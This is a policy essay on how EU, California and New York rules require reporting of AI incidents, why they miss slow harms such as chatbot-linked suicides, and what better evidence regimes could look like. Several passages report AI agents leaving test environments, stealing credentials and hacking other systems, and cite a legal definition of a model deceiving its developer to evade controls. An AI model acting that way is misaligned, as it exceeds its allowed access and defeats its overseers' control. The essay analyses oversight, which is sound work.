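Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those for biometric identification or for use in courts. It requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to health
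- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* says a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The provider must also meet a final deadline, counted from the day it, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident: two days for infrastructure failures and widespread infringements, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else. But an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a company that sees no link, perhaps because it never looked for one, can conclude that it has nothing to report.

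Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces amendments that postpone the rules defining high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it explained in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so the related duties bind nobody. Its example was a different article, but the reasoning applies equally to Article 73. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

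The delay does not affect the separate duty of companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission. These companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines similar to those in Article 73, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. A company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

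California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
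- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 2027 and uses the same definition.

| Rule | Practical start | Who reports | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities or the AI Office |
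| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Makers of the most capable models | The AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 2027 | Frontier developers | The state, with no duty to publish |

None of these rules requires a company to report how many people use its system, or for how long. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists four items for a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without names, but readers will not be able to calculate a rate of harm per use from incident totals alone.

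The deadlines also depend on somebody at the company noticing the problem. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used software to classify 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database. An organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). The rest were revealed by journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. The true share is probably higher, because problems that companies find and fix themselves rarely reach the database.

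### A break-in, a death and a small rise

These rules are best suited to events like the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If the EU's five-day limit had applied and begun on 19 July, when OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials, the company would have had until 24 July to report. It told the public on 21 July. Whether California's rule covered the attack is less clear, since nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents did evade controls, but lawyers could dispute whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

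An earlier report would have been more useful. OpenAI's staff caught agents misbehaving on the company's own network on 27 June. If a rule had required companies to report such near misses within five days, a regulator would have known by 2 July. With a 15-day limit, the report could have arrived on 12 July, the day after the attack began. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses.

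If a person died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, California's definition would not normally cover the death, because the model neither escaped control nor caused a catastrophe. Article 73 would not usually cover it either, even after 2027, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. The EU's code for general-purpose models fits best, because it requires a report within ten days if the company reasonably suspects that its model caused a death. But the company may know only that the account is no longer being used. It might first hear of the death from a lawyer's letter a year later, and the ten days would start then.

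If chatbots raised US suicides by 1%, or about 490 deaths a year, the increase would be even harder to detect. Suppose that a tenth of the roughly 48,800 people who die by suicide each year had used a chatbot heavily in their last month. If companies somehow learned of all 4,880 deaths and reported them, chatbots would have caused about one in ten, but regulators could not tell which from the reports. If companies reported only the deaths with an alarming conversation on record, regulators would receive perhaps 50 reports. They could not estimate the 490 extra deaths from either count without knowing how many similar people used chatbots and how many of them would have died anyway.

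Rules that cover only identified incidents therefore fail for this kind of harm, however short the reporting deadline. Under a rule like Article 73, Oklahoma's earthquake catalogue would have listed only the earthquakes that a well operator already suspected its own well of causing. The rules would also miss a fall in the hiring of young workers, because none of these lists of harms includes losing a job opportunity.

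### What has drawn enforcement so far

Authorities have acted mainly on hacking by AI agents and on what companies told their customers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The nine US states suing OpenAI also rely largely on consumer protection law.

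In each case an authority could name a company and point to an event or a public statement. None of these actions requires proof that a harm has become more common, so consumer protection law is a quick way to obtain internal records. Those records could later help researchers study slower harms. But an authority must first suspect a company of misleading people, and a company can be honest about a product that gradually harms its users.

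The EU's new powers have a similar gap. Under the July amendments, the AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to certain AI systems and order companies to keep data. But it can open a formal investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a company has broken the AI Act. A small rise in suicide among a chatbot's users would not by itself be a breach.

### Better evidence before anyone is sure

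Several proposals would give regulators information that doesn't depend on a company recognising its own incident. One would let anyone report a suspected harm, as patients and doctors already do for medicines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends such a system for AI, partly because it could show existing regulators where they already have the power to act. California accepts reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents.

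Extra reporters can give regulators more evidence, as they do in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a study of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, which estimated that 91% of collisions were reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. For chatbots, emergency doctors, teachers and relatives might play a similar role. Wei and Heim warn that people are less likely to volunteer information if it could lead to a fine, so a system for learning from incidents may need to be separate from one for punishment.

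Public reports would still rise after every news story, so regulators would also need regular figures on exposure. Each month, a large chatbot company could report how many people in each age group used each version of its model, for how many hours, and how many very long conversations they had. Mengesha and colleagues found that such figures are rarely public. Even Oklahoma's patchy injection records let researchers compare areas and years.

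Companies can fairly object to the work involved. The EU has already responded to that complaint in other areas with simpler paperwork for a new category of firms with fewer than 750 staff and limited revenue, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Staff numbers would be a poor cut-off for exposure figures, because a chatbot company with 50 employees can have millions of users. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible threshold, which would spare most small firms. A company with millions of users probably has the figures already.

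Researchers also need access to conversation logs, preferably linked to health records. Privacy is the most serious objection, since few records are more sensitive than what someone typed during a suicidal crisis. Even with names removed, people can sometimes be recognised from the remaining details. It would be safer to let approved researchers run their analysis on a secure system and take away only totals, and to link health records only for people who had agreed. The AI Office can already appoint outside experts, but it can use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which would probably rule out a general study of chatbots and suicide.

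Researchers studying a harm from last year also need the model that was in use then. Article 73 bars a provider from altering a system in ways that could affect an investigation until the provider has informed the authorities. That helps after a known incident, but not with a slow harm that nobody suspects until the model is gone. Companies would have to routinely archive every widely used version, including its safety filters and built-in instructions. The archive would be a target for thieves, so it would need the same protection as the current model.

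Regulators could ask companies to randomly stagger the release of new features as well as safeguards. People in later groups would wait longer for any benefit, but a few months' delay seems reasonable when a feature's safety is uncertain.

### Acting on a threshold

Better data would shorten the wait for proof but not end it, so some regulators may want to act earlier. They could announce in advance that a specific rise in a harm will trigger a specific, limited measure. Oklahoma's traffic-light permits worked similarly, in that a well could be shut down before anyone had proved that it caused earthquakes. People may be hurt while regulators wait for proof, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should draw on predictions and past experience as well as observed harms. But some alarms will be false, and a restriction could take a chatbot away from people it was helping.

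An invented example shows how to weigh these. A regulator monitors 100 chatbot features, such as long-term memory or late-night notifications. Five of them are harmful, and each causes 20 suicide attempts a month. Switching a harmful feature off for users at high risk would prevent 10 of the 20. Switching off any feature for these users, harmful or not, also leads to one attempt a month among those who had found it helpful.

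If p is the probability that a feature is harmful, the measure does more good than harm when

p × 10 > 1

so p has to be above 10%. Before any alarm it is only 5%, and the regulator should leave the feature alone. Suppose a statistical test catches 90% of harmful features and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It will flag 4.5 harmful features and 4.75 harmless ones on average, so p rises to 49% for a flagged feature. That is far short of proof but easily enough for the limited measure. A complete ban that prevented all 20 attempts but caused 15 would need p to be above 75%, so the same alarm would not justify it.

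The regulator could also use a stricter test that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless features. To keep a 90% chance of catching a harmful one, that test needs about 50% more data, so the wait grows from four months to six. The table assumes that a full study clears wrongly flagged features two years after the alarm.

| | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before acting | 4 months | 6 months |
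| Harmless features restricted | 4.75 | 0.95 |
| Attempts caused by false alarms | 114 | 23 |
| Attempts that earlier action would have prevented | 162 | 243 |
| Total | 276 | 266 |

The stricter test performs slightly better. If the measure prevented 20 attempts a month instead of 10, the quicker test would be better by about 80 attempts, because twice as many preventable attempts would happen during each month of waiting. The right threshold therefore depends as much on how well the measure works as on how reliable the alarm is.

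Nobody has these numbers for a real chatbot, which is a strong objection to setting thresholds now. A regulator could begin with measures that inconvenience users little, such as extra crisis support in long conversations, and introduce them for randomly chosen groups to find out how many attempts they prevent. It would need thresholds for both total harm and harm per hour of use, since one can rise while the other falls. Each measure should have an expiry date, so that a false alarm doesn't become a permanent rule. The regulator could extend a measure if the company withheld the data needed to settle the question, which would give the company a reason to share its logs.
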